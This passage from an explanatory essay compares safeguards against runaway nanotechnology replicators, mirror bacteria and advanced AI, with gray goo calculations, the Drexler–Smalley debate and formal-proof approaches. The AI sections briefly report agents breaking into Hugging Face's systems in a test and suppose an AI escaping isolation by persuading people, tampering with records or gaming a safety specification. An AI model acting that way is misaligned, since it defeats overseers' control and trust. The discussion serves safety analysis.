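where M₀ is the starting mass, t is the elapsed time and τ is the time a replicator takes to build its own mass. Freitas starts with a single machine of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. All living matter weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg and is 23% carbon, so there is enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of replicators. Solving for time gives t = τ · ln(M/M₀). The final mass is about 7 × 10³² times the starting mass, and the natural logarithm of that number is 75.6. If τ is 100 seconds, the whole conversion takes about 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

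The 100-second figure comes from Drexler's design for a molecular arm that makes a million placements a second. Arms moving a hundred times faster might cut τ to one second and the conversion to 76 seconds. Freitas considers this probably unachievable because such arms would run hot, which would cause more errors. In one design, a nanoscale force sensor gives a false reading 0.2% of the time at 300 kelvins (27°C) and 16% of the time at 1,000 kelvins. Finishing each machine before putting it to work would be simpler. The mass would then double every 100 seconds, and the 109 doublings would take about three hours.

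In this model, starting with a kilogram of replicators instead of one invisible speck only shortens the two hours to about one. Because the replicators double every 100 seconds, most of the damage comes late, and 99.9% of the biosphere's usable carbon is still untouched 17 minutes before it runs out.

### Wind, sulfur and waste heat

The formula holds only while every replicator has fresh material within reach. After a release at one site, the machines in the middle soon run out and only those at the edge can keep copying themselves, so growth depends on how fast the edge moves. Wind averages about 10 meters per second worldwide, and at that speed it would carry replicators halfway around the globe in about 23 days. Freitas gives about 30 days in his table of dispersal times.

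Freitas's figure falls to 3 days if the machines are released from a hundred sites spaced evenly around the world, and to 40 minutes with a million sites. He concludes that dispersal is no great obstacle, which is right for a planned attack, but an accident normally starts in one place. Even if some machines travelled ahead on aircraft, as viruses do, a laboratory leak would probably take weeks to reach the whole planet, however fast the replicators copied themselves.

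Needing scarce elements also slows copying. Published designs for diamond-like machine parts contain 4% to 8% sulfur by weight, while living things contain only about 0.2%. A replicator built that way would have to process a lot of matter to get enough sulfur, which could make each copy take up to 41 times as long. At that upper limit, a τ of 100 seconds becomes more than an hour, and the two-hour conversion becomes three and a half days. A designer could avoid much of this delay by choosing other elements, so this limit applies only to some designs.

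Waste heat is much harder to eliminate by design. Freitas uses Drexler's estimate that building with carbon-rich materials gives off about 100 megajoules per kilogram of product. A kilogram of replicators that builds its own mass every 100 seconds therefore gives off a million watts. At the end of the two-hour conversion, the full mass would give off nearly 7,000 times as much heat as the sun delivers to Earth's surface. Long before then, the remaining plants and animals would have boiled or burned, and the replicators would have run out of material to build with.

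To find a pace that the planet could bear, Freitas balances the heat reaching Earth's surface against the heat leaving it:

P(sun) + P(replicators) = 4πR² · ε · σ · T⁴

The left side is the incoming power, which is 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight plus the heat the replicators give off. The right side is the power the surface radiates into space. 4πR² is Earth's surface area, ε is how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator (Freitas uses 0.97), σ is a physical constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. If more heat arrives, T rises until the two sides are equal again.

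With no replicators, the equation gives 281 kelvins. At 285 kelvins, 4°C warmer, the surface radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more. Replicators could therefore give off 10¹⁶ watts, roughly a thousand times the power humanity was using in 2000, while keeping the warming to 4°C. Freitas's figures imply that the last doubling would release about 5 × 10²³ joules of heat. At 10¹⁶ watts, that would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

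His results for other cases show how much depends on the energy used per kilogram. These are the shortest possible times for the last doubling:

| Average temperature reached | 100 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (4°C warmer) | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (19°C warmer) | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 373 K (water boils) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

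In one example, Freitas lets the average temperature rise to 300 kelvins. Replicators with a τ of 100 seconds reach the heat limit when they weigh about 50 million tonnes, or 0.001% of all living matter. If we ignore the wind, they get there in less than two hours. The remaining 17 or so doublings take seven months, because each must take about twice as long as the one before.

The 20 months may be an overestimate. An output of 5 × 10²³ joules in the last doubling amounts to 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter on Earth, although most of that matter would end up as sludge, not machines. Elsewhere in the paper, Freitas calculates that burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10²³ joules. The equation already counts sunlight, so the replicators couldn't add much more heat than that unless they found another fuel. At 10¹⁶ watts, they would release 10²³ joules in about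 four months. However, Freitas leaves out greenhouse gases, which would trap some of the heat and force the replicators to go more slowly. It is safest to read his result as a matter of months if the replicators waste a lot of energy.

### Would anyone notice in time?

Freitas concludes that every scenario he examined permits early detection. Replicators that copy quickly give off a lot of heat, which infrared satellites could look for. One tonne of replicators that copy themselves in 100 seconds would give off a gigawatt, about as much power as a large power station delivers. Very slow replicators stay cooler and might escape the satellites, but they would need years to spread. They would also have to outpace the regrowth of living things, which Freitas estimates could replace between 0.4% and 10% of their total mass each year.

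Freitas's own figures for airborne replicators, which he calls gray dust, are less comforting. These machines would take carbon from the air and energy from sunlight, without touching living matter. Starting from one machine and ignoring the time needed to spread, they would block 1% of the world's sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after two days. Ordinary measurements of sunlight would give three and a half hours' warning. The dust would be hard to detect in other ways, because even if it covered the whole sky, each cubic meter of air would contain only 0.085 milligrams, not much more than the 0.05 typical of a Western industrial city. Freitas suggests that better versions of the dust monitors used in chip factories could raise the alarm far earlier, but someone would have to develop and install them beforehand.

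In May 2000, members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, argued over the paper. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, praised Freitas for supplying numbers but rejected his reassuring conclusion. He argued that the 20-month schedule makes sense only for replicators that are avoiding notice, and that people would notice the loss of New York regardless of the global temperature. Robert Bradbury, who had reviewed the paper before publication, agreed, but replied in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (Bradbury, 2000) that its purpose was to set limits rather than to describe a likely course of events.

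Finney's objection means that the 20-month figure does not predict how long people would have in an accident. Unless its designers had made it slow, an escaped replicator would not limit warming to 4°C. It would copy as fast as it could and stop only where it had overheated its own surroundings. But it would also be much easier to detect than the stealthy replicator in the calculation.

The disagreement about energy is harder to settle. Finney pointed out that Drexler's figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram describes machines whose designers were not trying to save energy. Plants use about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, and Drexler thought 0.1 was possible in theory. Finney calculated that at 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. Bradbury replied that he knew of no evidence that a replicator could be both fast and efficient. He argued that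 chemical steps that waste little energy have to proceed slowly, and that evolution took billions of years to make living things as efficient as they are. That seems a fair reason to doubt the 0.1 figure, at least for early machines. It is a weaker argument against 10, which is only about four times better than a plant. Neither of them had a working design.

Finney also complained that Freitas treats detection as the hard part and defense as the easy one. To protect the whole biosphere, Freitas proposes about 10²¹ microscopic monitors that would enter and inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Against gray dust, he proposes a planet-wide net that defensive nanorobots from a million launch sites would drag through the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. Finney replied that these would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that the replicators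 could destroy the world ten times over before the defenses were ready. He also found it odd that Freitas assumed such advanced defenders but attackers less efficient than grass.

Bradbury thought defense could start with much simpler tools. Existing instruments can watch for unusual heat and gases, and breaking a delicate machine takes far less energy than building one. He suggested using neutron beams, and expected nanorobots to "drop like flies" in lightning strikes. But he conceded that defense depends on preparation. If the weapons are ready, he wrote, the difference between 7 and 20 months doesn't matter, but even 20 months won't help much if nobody has taken the threat seriously.

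The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sided with Finney in another reply on the list (Yudkowsky 2000). He doubted that military replicators would wait passively for the nets, since a machine that sentries can detect might also detect the sentries and hide. This applies to an accident only if the escaped machine is a weapon. His other criticism applies more widely. In sizing the shield for gray dust, Freitas assumes that a single broken bond disables a replicator. This assumption is cautious for an engineer trying to show that nanomachines can work, but optimistic in an estimate of how fast they could multiply. A sturdier machine could carry less shielding and so be smaller, and a smaller machine copies itself faster.

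So early detection is plausible for a wasteful replicator on land if someone is watching for it, but much less certain for an efficient or airborne one. None of the calculations shows that anyone could stop a replicator after detecting it.

### Could such machines exist at all?

The best-known critic of the idea was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow carbon molecules. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes him as saying in 2001, "Self-replicating, mechanical nanobots are simply not possible in our world." He argued that an assembler would have to control many atoms in a tiny space to control a reaction, and that its fingers, also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. He also argued that the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not detach at its destination.

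*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains four letters in which the two men debated this. Drexler replied that his assemblers would have no such fingers. They would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbors and don't need to be handled separately. Enzymes already carry out precise chemistry without fingers, as do ribosomes, which build proteins in living cells.

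Smalley then used the comparison with enzymes to argue against Drexler. Enzymes work in water, he said, and nothing that works in water can make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern technology. An assembler that used enzymes would be a kind of life, with life's weaknesses, while one that worked without water would need a chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries. Drexler answered that machinery could replace the water. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together in the right orientation and keep them away from unwanted partners, inside a desktop factory containing "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Smalley replied that two molecules pushed together will react, but usually not in the way intended, and that very few reactions would work reliably.

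By the end, Smalley and Drexler were partly arguing about different things. Smalley wanted to know which reactions would work, while Drexler kept describing a factory. Smalley also cared about the effect on the public. He had read school essays by children who were afraid of nanobots, and he accused Drexler of scaring them.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that the fat and sticky fingers objections apply to mechanosynthesis, the use of mechanical positioning to make chemical bonds, and not to self-replication. Bacteria already self-replicate. If Smalley was right, Drexler's dry, diamond-like replicator can't exist, and Freitas's calculations describe something nobody could build. A water-based replicator would still be possible, but it would have to compete with natural microbes on roughly equal terms.

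British scientific opinion in 2004 was more concerned with ordinary nanoparticles, which do not replicate, than with self-replicating machines. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), written jointly with the Royal Academy of Engineering, saw an immediate need for research on how nanoparticles affect health and the environment, and recommended regulation to control people's exposure to them. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) took a position between Drexler and Smalley, calling the gray goo vision "probably wide of the mark" but expecting great benefits from radical forms of nanotechnology.

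### What laboratories can do now

For two decades the dispute was mostly theoretical. Since December 2025, experiments have borne on it directly, all from one company, CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote its papers, so the strongest evidence that mechanosynthesis works comes from people who have argued for it since the beginning.

*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's method, which reverses the usual arrangement of a scanning tunneling microscope. The microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and forms an image from the tiny electric current that crosses the gap. It can also push atoms around, but the operator rarely knows how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, which makes the chemistry unpredictable. In the inverted version,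 the moving part ends in a flat, clean silicon crystal, and the sharp points are tall molecules, all with the same known structure, standing on the opposite surface.

Each of these molecules can both image the silicon and alter it. The operators use one to image the silicon, then remove the molecule's iodine cap to expose a reactive pair of carbon atoms. They line the molecule up with a chosen spot, switch off the voltage and bring the molecule and the silicon together in steps of 50 trillionths of a meter until they react. When the operators pull them apart, the molecule either takes an atom with it or leaves its carbon pair behind. They check the result with a fresh molecule, which can also do the next job.

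Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the method to build. They placed nine carbon pairs in the shape of an X, and by adding one pair on top of another they made a chain of four carbon atoms, their longest. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, concentrated on taking silicon atoms away and removed about ten in sequence. These are the success rates:

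| Operation | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair to four carbons | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
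| Remove one silicon atom, redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |

Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* argues that the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems have turned out to be design problems rather than physical barriers. The article is written for supporters of cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. They have an interest in that conclusion because reviving anyone would require molecular repairs. Still, the experiments support Drexler on this narrow point. The reactions take place in a vacuum, without enzymes or water, and the carbon detaches from the tool.

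Smalley's other complaint has held up better. When Blue and colleagues pressed their original tool against bare silicon, it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, or 54 percent. They got reliable results after preparing the site or redesigning the tool. Very few reactions work so far: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, and attaching carbon pairs to silicon or to each other.

Reliability matters more as the product gets bigger. If the four building steps in the table succeed independently of one another, all four go right about 70% of the time and produce a pattern of eight carbon atoms. If every operation matched the 97% success rate of the best step, a hundred in a row would go right only about 5% of the time, and Freitas's smallest replicator has 70 million atoms. Builders can correct some errors. Blue and colleagues removed a stray silicon atom left by one operation. But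 a replicator would have to find and fix its own mistakes while performing about a million operations a second, whereas these researchers stop to take an image after each attempt. Biostasis lists reloadable tools, automation and independent replication among the things still to come.

Researchers outside the company are also making progress. MIT (2026) announced in May that its researchers, with Oak Ridge National Laboratory and others, could precisely move tens of thousands of atoms within a material in minutes at room temperature. Most earlier methods needed extreme cold and a high vacuum. The researchers aim to give materials unusual quantum properties. Rearranging atoms inside an existing solid is a long way from building a machine, but the work shows that single atoms can sometimes be controlled quickly and without extreme cold.

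None of this work includes self-replication. Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, a page on a nanotechnology news site, compares the imagined replicator with existing small machines and finds that none of them copies itself. Today's microscopic robots get their power from outside sources, such as magnets or light, and usually need someone to steer them. The Ottawa experiments depend on their surroundings even more. Chemists make the tool molecules elsewhere, and each one gives up its carbon only once. The microscope supplies the movement, people and outside computers supply the instructions, and most of the work takes place in an ultra-high vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero. A runaway replicator would need substitutes for all of this that fit in a body about a tenth of a micrometer across and work outdoors, even in rain.

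## Preventing the accident by design

Developers can test how a machine behaves, or they can build it without the ability to do the harm they fear. In the tuberculosis story, they could test the system in a thousand simulated clinics to see whether it ever tampers with the database, or they could give it no way to change the database at all. Clean tests are evidence about situations like those tested, while withholding access also protects against situations nobody thought of, as long as the system never gains that access and has no other way to do the same harm.

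This approach suits replicators well because a machine can't run away if it lacks any one of several abilities. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research and advocacy group quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, lists five: travel, a protective shell, onboard instructions, digestion of raw material, and fabrication.

### Four safeguards for replicators

Bostrom lists four precautions that responsible engineers could take, and each interrupts a runaway at a different step.

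The simplest precaution is to build machines that can't copy themselves. A spill of them might still be poisonous, as a chemical spill can be, but it would not grow. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recommends this design for medical devices, which a factory could make and a doctor could inject and later remove. Without copying machinery, the devices would also be smaller and simpler. But one nanoscale machine builds almost nothing in a day, so a manufacturer who needs trillions of them will be tempted to let them build each other. Manufacturers will keep to the precaution only if they have another way to make enough machines.

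Engineers could also make the machines depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild, often called a "vitamin". An escaped machine could then copy itself only until it used up the supply it took along. The safeguard fails if nature turns out to contain a substitute, if industry starts spilling the chemical, or if a changed machine no longer needs it. The last of these becomes more likely as more machines are made. Suppose one copy in a billion loses the need for its vitamin. A plant that makes a trillion copies will then produce about a thousand such machines. If each machine needs two vitamins and loses each need independently at that rate, the expected number free of both falls to one millionth. But a programmer could delete both requirements while fixing something else, and a calculation that assumes independent failures does not account for this.

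Sealed environments prevent a machine from escaping even if its designers have misjudged what it can do. They fail through leaks and mistakes. A small leak from a chemical plant usually does little harm, but one escape is enough for a replicator that can live outdoors to spread.

Bostrom's remaining precaution is to design the machine so that almost any mutation stops it from working, which blocks adaptation. Bacteria can adapt because they survive many copying errors, and natural selection works on the survivors. The Foresight Institute, an organization that promotes nanotechnology, recommends encrypting a replicator's blueprint. One wrong character in an ordinary blueprint might alter only one part, but with a suitable cipher it turns the whole text into nonsense, and the copy can't build anything. This helps to preserve a vitamin requirement, because a mutation that might have removed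 the requirement also stops the copy from working. Encryption does not help with a mistake in the original design, which every copy would reproduce perfectly, or with damage to parts that the blueprint does not control.

### Factories instead of free replicators

Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and Drexler proposed another way to manufacture in large quantities in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004). Their factory would hold specialized machines in fixed positions, with conveyors carrying parts between them. It could make the parts for another factory, so capacity could still double repeatedly, but no machine inside could copy itself alone.

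*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a design for tiny robotic arms that multiply exponentially, as a runaway replicator would, but cannot do so independently. The arms sit on two facing surfaces, and those on each surface assemble more arms on the other. Their number doubles from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on until the surfaces are full. The arms only assemble parts that another process has made, and they get their power and instructions from outside.

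The fixed factory lacks most of the Center's five abilities. Its machines can't travel or digest leaves, and they don't need a shell. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, compares a machine taken out of such a factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket.

Engineers also have a selfish reason to prefer this design. A machine that has to survive in a forest needs equipment that is useless in a factory, so leaving that equipment out makes production cheaper as well as safer. Most safety measures cost money, and companies under pressure look for ways to avoid them, but here a company would have to spend extra to create the danger.

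The Center says that molecular manufacturing poses "absolutely no risk of creating gray goo by accident". That claim is reasonable for the factories, though nobody has built one, but too strong for the technology as a whole, because a versatile factory could make a free replicator if someone ordered one. According to Jacobstein, the main risk comes from the products rather than the factory. The Center itself worries about irresponsible hobbyists. If one of them built a replicator out of curiosity and then lost control of it, that would be an accident in the sense used here.

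### Rules for people who follow rules

In February 1999 the Foresight Institute and a sister organization held a workshop in Monterey, California, to draft rules for a future nanotechnology industry. Drexler and Merkle took part. The central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Under the supporting rules, designers should consider broadcasting instructions to the machines instead of storing them on board, routing control signals so that a detached piece can't work alone, and giving each device an expiry date. Replicating systems should also leave records so that investigators can trace them. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the rules "a bit too cautious", but added that people could relax them later.

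Compliance with the nanotechnology guidelines is voluntary. The 2006 version consists largely of scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments rate themselves from 0 to 5. Jacobstein cites as a precedent the guidelines for genetic engineering that the U.S. National Institutes of Health issued in the 1970s. Privately funded laboratories kept submitting their plans for review even though they did not have to. The nanotechnology guidelines have had less success. Their first corporate supporter was Zyvex, which employed Freitas and Merkle, who had both helped write them. In 2003 the U.S. House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and their release into nature. The final law required a study only of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

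Design rules only work if people follow them. Jacobstein points out that a ban that is 99.99% effective still leaves the 0.01% who ignore it. A pesticide ban that stopped 99.99% of use would prevent nearly all of the damage, but a single replicator could start runaway replication, so the last 0.01% might do as much harm as if there were no ban. Governments have had some success in limiting nuclear weapons, partly because the raw materials are scarce, but replicators could be built from carbon, which is abundant.

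The proposed answers combine law with defense. In 2000 Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on building free-living replicators from nonbiological parts, but would still have allowed computer simulations. Phoenix and Drexler also wanted to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* supports banning only the dangerous kinds, because a general ban would push the work into secret laboratories with poor precautions and leave responsible groups without defenses. It quotes the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who argues that German missiles hit London, rather than British missiles hitting Germany, because of an 1875 British law against private experiments with explosives and rockets. A law passed some seventy years earlier seems a weak explanation. The concern that bans would push work into secret is harder to dismiss,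 especially where a military wants a weapon that the rules forbid.

### Mirror bacteria, a decision not to build

Biologists have recently faced a similar choice about a living replicator. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. It would function normally if it had suitable food, but immune systems and predators that identify bacteria by the shape of their molecules might not recognize it, so it might escape much of what keeps natural microbes in check.

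In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that they could not rule out a mirror bacterium spreading through many ecosystems and causing lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Most of them had at first doubted that the danger was serious, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Kate Adamala and John Glass, who began work on a mirror cell around 2018, now argue that such work should stop, though they say they seldom favor banning research (*Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*).

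The group considered two of the precautions on Bostrom's list and found them inadequate for this case. Biologists could make the bacteria depend on nutrients absent from nature, but evolution or human error could undo the dependence. Adding more such dependencies would make escape less likely but still possible. Sealed laboratories have accidents fairly regularly, even at high levels of containment. Adamala and colleagues add that once bacteria with a built-in safeguard exist, someone else can remove the safeguard, which would be much easier than creating the first mirror bacterium. They therefore recommend that nobody create mirror organisms, with or without safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary.

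This does not refute Bostrom's list, which concerns machines. Bacteria evolve readily, while an engineer could perhaps build a nanomachine that does not. But the point about removing safeguards applies to both.

The scientists' case rests on experiments with mirror molecules and on established biology, because no mirror organism exists to study. However, The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that a mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer natural nutrients. Still, deciding against creating mirror bacteria does not require certainty, because little would be lost. Mirror molecules may make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without mirror bacteria, and the 38 scientists did not want new limits on that research.

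Scientific bodies have since largely taken the same position. In an entreaty from a 2025 meeting at Asilomar, California, reproduced by Think Global Health, researchers, funders and policymakers said that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The World Health Organization has not issued a ban, but its *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes few foreseeable benefits and a plausible risk of catastrophic harm. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, recommends agreeing on "red lines" well before anyone can make such an organism. The U.S. National Academies held a workshop on the science and its governance and published the proceedings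 in 2026.

Scientists have not settled how early to stop research that could lead to a mirror bacterium. Some of the techniques involved are also used in harmless research, and WHO reports that discussion continues about which of them, if any, to avoid.

None of these bodies can forbid anything. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, goes further by refusing federal money for creating mirror organisms. Researchers who fail to recognize and report prohibited work can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. But the policy only strongly encourages laboratories that take no federal money to adopt similar controls, and it acknowledges that stopping all such work would require legislation. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, no government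 had outlawed mirror-life research by September 2026, and scientists disagree about whether to ban it now.

The gap in the Foresight rules exists here too, but it is narrower for now. Most estimates put mirror life at least a decade away, and creating it would take large investments and major technical advances, so few groups could defy the consensus. That protection will weaken as the work gets cheaper. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, therefore recommends starting on laws and treaties now, because they take years. It treats countermeasures as a limited fallback.

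### AI without goals of its own

Hardly anyone needs mirror bacteria, so giving them up is a small loss. Because giving up advanced AI would mean losing a great deal, researchers have looked for designs that remove a dangerous ability but keep most of the AI's usefulness.

Some of the nanotechnology precautions also apply to AI. Developers can run an AI on isolated computers, much like the sealed environment, or deny it access to the files it would need to copy itself. These measures help, but an AI may get past them. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and a superintelligence would presumably be better at finding a way through. It could also persuade someone to let it out, since people have to read its answers for it to be useful.

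A more ambitious idea is to build an AI that has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes such a system under the name "Scientist AI". It would only explain observations and answer questions, not choose actions to bring about an outcome, so it would have no count to keep low and no reason to resist retraining. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

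The system would have two parts. One proposes theories that could explain the data and estimates how likely each is. The other answers questions by combining the theories, each weighted by its probability. The chance that an action causes harm is then

P(harm | data) = Σ P(harm | theory) · P(theory | data)

where the sum runs over all the theories.

Suppose the tuberculosis agent proposes to close a laboratory, and the Scientist AI must evaluate the plan first. It gives a 90% probability to the theory that other laboratories will take over the tests, in which case the chance of serious harm is 1%. It gives 10% to the theory that patients will go undiagnosed, in which case the chance is 80%. The overall chance of serious harm is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 8.9%. If the ministry forbids anything with more than a 5% chance of serious harm, the Scientist AI blocks the closure. A system that considered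 only the most probable theory would have put the chance at 1% and allowed the closure.

Bengio and colleagues want training to reward AI systems for explaining what people write instead of imitating it or pleasing a grader. That addresses two of the ways current models seem to acquire unwanted goals. But a system rewarded for accuracy could still learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. For example, a forecast that a clinic will fail could lead the ministry to close it. Training only on fixed past data removes this incentive, since no answer can change the data. The incentive would return if developers kept training the system on the results of its own advice.

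People can also turn a system that only answers questions into an agent. A short program could ask the system which action would lower the count fastest, carry it out, and ask again. The combination pursues a goal even though the question-answering part has none. Many people would want the combination. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would beat passive tools commercially, because customers want the work done and because a system that chooses its own actions can learn faster.

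AI differs most from nanotechnology in how much usefulness is lost when designers leave out a dangerous ability. A nanomachine that can't survive in a forest is cheaper to make and just as useful in a factory, but an AI that can't pursue goals lacks much of what customers pay for. The Scientist AI therefore seems more promising as a check on agents than as a replacement for them, though it would have to be good enough to recognize harm hidden in the plans of the agent it judges.

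### What a proof can cover

Mathematical proof would offer stronger assurance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, describes an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how actions affect the world. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the AI's behavior meets the specification in every case the world model allows, or that the chance of violating it stays below a stated limit.

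For the tuberculosis system, the specification might say that the number of people tested in each district must never fall by more than a tenth. The AI could submit each plan with a proof that it meets this specification, and a small, simple verifier could check every step and reject any plan whose proof fails. The verifier would not need to analyze the network that does the planning.

When Dalrymple and colleagues published the idea, an obvious objection was the labor that proofs required. The best-known proven software was seL4, an operating system core that a team in Australia verified in 2009. Proving its roughly 8,700 lines of code took around 20 person-years. Since then, AI has greatly reduced the human labor that machine-checked proofs require. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, a computer-checked version of the classification of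 finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, finished the work in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

The labor of proving things is therefore a much weaker objection than it was in 2024. Deciding what to prove is still hard, because nobody has an agreed mathematical statement of "this system will not seriously harm people". The classification theorem did not have this problem, since mathematicians had agreed on what it says and it concerns objects that exist only by definition.

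A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. If the specification counts tests, a plan can satisfy it by testing the same healthy people every week. The developers could add a rule against that, but then they would be trying to list every bad plan in advance, the same problem they had with the training signal.

The proof also holds only if the world model is right. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three programs with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs. They found no errors in the proven protocols, which suggests that the proofs worked. The bugs came from false assumptions about the surrounding computers and networks, mostly where the verified parts met ordinary software. Engineers understand computers and networks far better than they understand a country's health system.

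Errors in the model matter more when a powerful planner uses it. An engineer who slightly misjudges the wind can still build a safe bridge, because the wind does not search for the bridge's weak point. An AI that searches millions of permitted plans for the highest score will tend to find plans that score well because the model is wrong. A margin of safety helps only if the model's errors are smaller than the margin, and the proof cannot establish that they are.

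Proof is more useful for narrow properties of things that people have built and can describe exactly. Programmers could prove that the tuberculosis database accepts no change without a valid key, so the ministry would know that the AI can't edit the records through a programming error. The proof would assume that no official gives the AI the key, so the ministry would have to check that separately. When proofs take little work, it is practical to prove such properties for much of the software around an AI.

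## Ruling out a disaster by calculation before the first trial

If the first failure could leave no chance for a second attempt, examination has to start with calculations before the first trial. Physicists have done this several times since 1942. They studied bombs and particle colliders rather than AI or nanotechnology, but their calculations are the best-documented attempts to show that an experiment will not destroy the world, and some of them contain mistakes.

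### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

In 1942, about eight physicists were at Berkeley working on the theory of an atomic bomb when Edward Teller asked what the explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that hit each other hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the bomb set off such reactions, and they heated the surrounding air enough to set off more, the whole atmosphere might burn. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, by the science writer Horgan, includes a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalls that J. Robert Oppenheimer went to warn his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe says he calculated how likely the nuclei were to fuse and found it "just incredibly unlikely".

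Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos. In 1946, a year after the first bomb test, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a classified report. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain the argument in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Fusion adds energy to the hot air, but electrons in the air give off X-rays as they pass near nuclei. The atmosphere is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss.

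Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed the worst. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that any two nuclei that met would react, although electrical repulsion keeps most pairs apart. They also assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electron volts (MeV), the most its fragments could carry, and that all this energy stayed nearby.

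Even so, the loss exceeded the gain at every temperature. The "safety factor", the loss divided by the gain, fell as the temperature rose, to a thin margin of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees). But a nuclear explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees, where the margin is much larger. And in a fireball big enough to keep a reaction going, the X-rays would collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off even more energy.

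Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called for more work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. They allowed for a distant possibility that "some other less simple mode of burning" could sustain itself, and that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred meters might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination.

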